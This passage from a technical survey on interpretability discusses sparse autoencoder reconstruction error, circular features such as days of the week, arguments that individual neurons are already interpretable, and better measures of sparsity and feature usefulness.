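### What reconstruction is good for

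The part of an activation that an explanation leaves out often matters. The survey describes a replacement model that Ameisen and co-authors built for an 18-layer language model, using transcoders with 10 million features in total. When they traced how inputs influence outputs, 39% of the weighted influence passed through reconstruction errors. Marks and co-authors found that removing the reconstruction errors in a model's residual stream severely disrupted the circuits they had identified.

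A poor reconstruction score can therefore rule out a dictionary as a full account of the activations, but only if the L0 is high enough. The true dictionary in *Sparse but Wrong* scored poorly at an L0 of 5 but would have had zero error at an L0 of 11, so a poor score at one low L0 may result only from the sparsity limit. A dictionary that reconstructs poorly at every reasonable L0 is missing something.

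Variance is a rough guide to how much the missing part matters. Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance at one site in GPT-2 Small had no functional effect at positions after the first token of a text. Their SAE trained on squared error still used 593 atoms for that direction, compared with two in an end-to-end SAE.

### Doubts about the sparse linear model

All these arguments assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, but some features are not single directions. Engels and co-authors found that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on one circle and the months of the year as points on another.

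A sparse dictionary can reconstruct a circle well without having an atom that corresponds to the circle. If the circle is centred on the bias and k = 1, then 4 evenly spaced atoms leave 18% of the variance unexplained, 8 leave 5% and 16 leave 1.3%. The error keeps falling as more atoms split the circle into shorter arcs. With k = 2, four atoms at right angles reconstruct the circle exactly. If the data are instead seven points on the circle, one for each day of the week, the k = 1 optimum is one atom per day. These atoms are easy to label, but the order of the days appears only in the angles between them.

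Bhalla and co-authors saw something similar on Llama-3.1-8B, where five types of SAE used far more atoms for a curved feature than the number of dimensions it occupies. It is less clear whether models compute with these shapes. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching in the circular part of an activation reproduced most of the effect of patching the whole layer. But another group produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

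Late in 2026, several researchers questioned whether a learned dictionary is necessary at all. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable. The essay, from the interpretability company Goodfire, treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these units have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

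Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing to gradual growth. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the name John in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

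Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's internal state. The vectors form a dictionary that needs no separate training, and the activations are the codes, which the model itself computes, so Bricken and colleagues' worry doesn't apply. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

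How sparse the neurons appear depends on whether one counts their share or their number. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the strongest neurons in every layer of a Qwen model. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the loss by 2.9%. That is several times the 20 to 100 active atoms of a typical SAE, although an SAE usually covers only one layer. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

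These findings weaken the case that interpreting neurons requires a learned dictionary. But superposition remains in the activations that most SAEs are trained on. A transformer usually has more neurons than its internal state has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap there even if each neuron has only one function.

### What a better target would measure

A better target would first test whether an atom is active everywhere its concept is present. Models trained on board games allow this test because the state of the board is known. In a 2024 study by Karvonen and co-authors, the best SAEs on a chess model scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. SAEs with 8,192 atoms did better than SAEs with 4,096 on tests that use the board, but the difference didn't show up in scores that don't use it.

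For ordinary text, researchers have only indirect measures of this kind, and Mencattini and colleagues propose a way to check them. Forbidding mixed atoms cannot improve the best achievable error or L0, so if one SAE has both lower error and lower L0 than another, they expect it to be at least as mixed. On TopK SAEs for Gemma, automated interpretability scores gave the opposite ordering in 89% of such pairs. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because the theorem concerns the least mixed SAE possible at each error and L0, while the test compares particular SAEs trained without any pressure to avoid mixing.

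Sparsity also needs a better measure than the number of active atoms. Suppose half the inputs contain no animal, a quarter are dogs and a quarter are other animals. A dictionary with separate atoms for "animal" and "dog" has an average L0 of 0.75, while the absorbed dictionary, which uses only the "dog" atom for dogs, has 0.5. But both need an average of 1.5 bits to specify which atoms are active. The first needs 1 bit for "animal or not" and another bit for "dog or not" on the half of inputs that are animals. The absorbed dictionary has to distinguish three cases with the same probabilities, so it needs the same number of bits. Counting bits therefore removes the reward for absorption, provided the code can exploit the hierarchy, but it doesn't favour the true dictionary.

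Knowledge of how the data are organised can supply the missing preference. Mencattini and colleagues point out that, for image models, shuffling an image's patches does not change the usual loss. They added terms that encourage neighbouring patches to share part of their codes. This improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings and made SAE features on DINOv2 match visual concepts better, but it increased the squared reconstruction error.

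The target also has to include each feature's effect on the model. End-to-end objectives include only the effect of the reconstruction as a whole. The survey describes a finer test by Gurnee and co-authors, who built directions from how strongly a change in the activation affects the probability of each word. A few of these directions could express only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector. Replacing that part with the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the vector was replaced.

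Such measures can also test usefulness directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

An experiment of this kind could decide between the two dictionaries for animals and dogs. A researcher would subtract the direction a from the activations for dogs and for cats, and check whether the model loses the same abilities in both cases, such as predicting that the animal breathes. If it does, the model has a shared variable for "animal", and the first dictionary describes the model better even though it needs 50% more active atoms.
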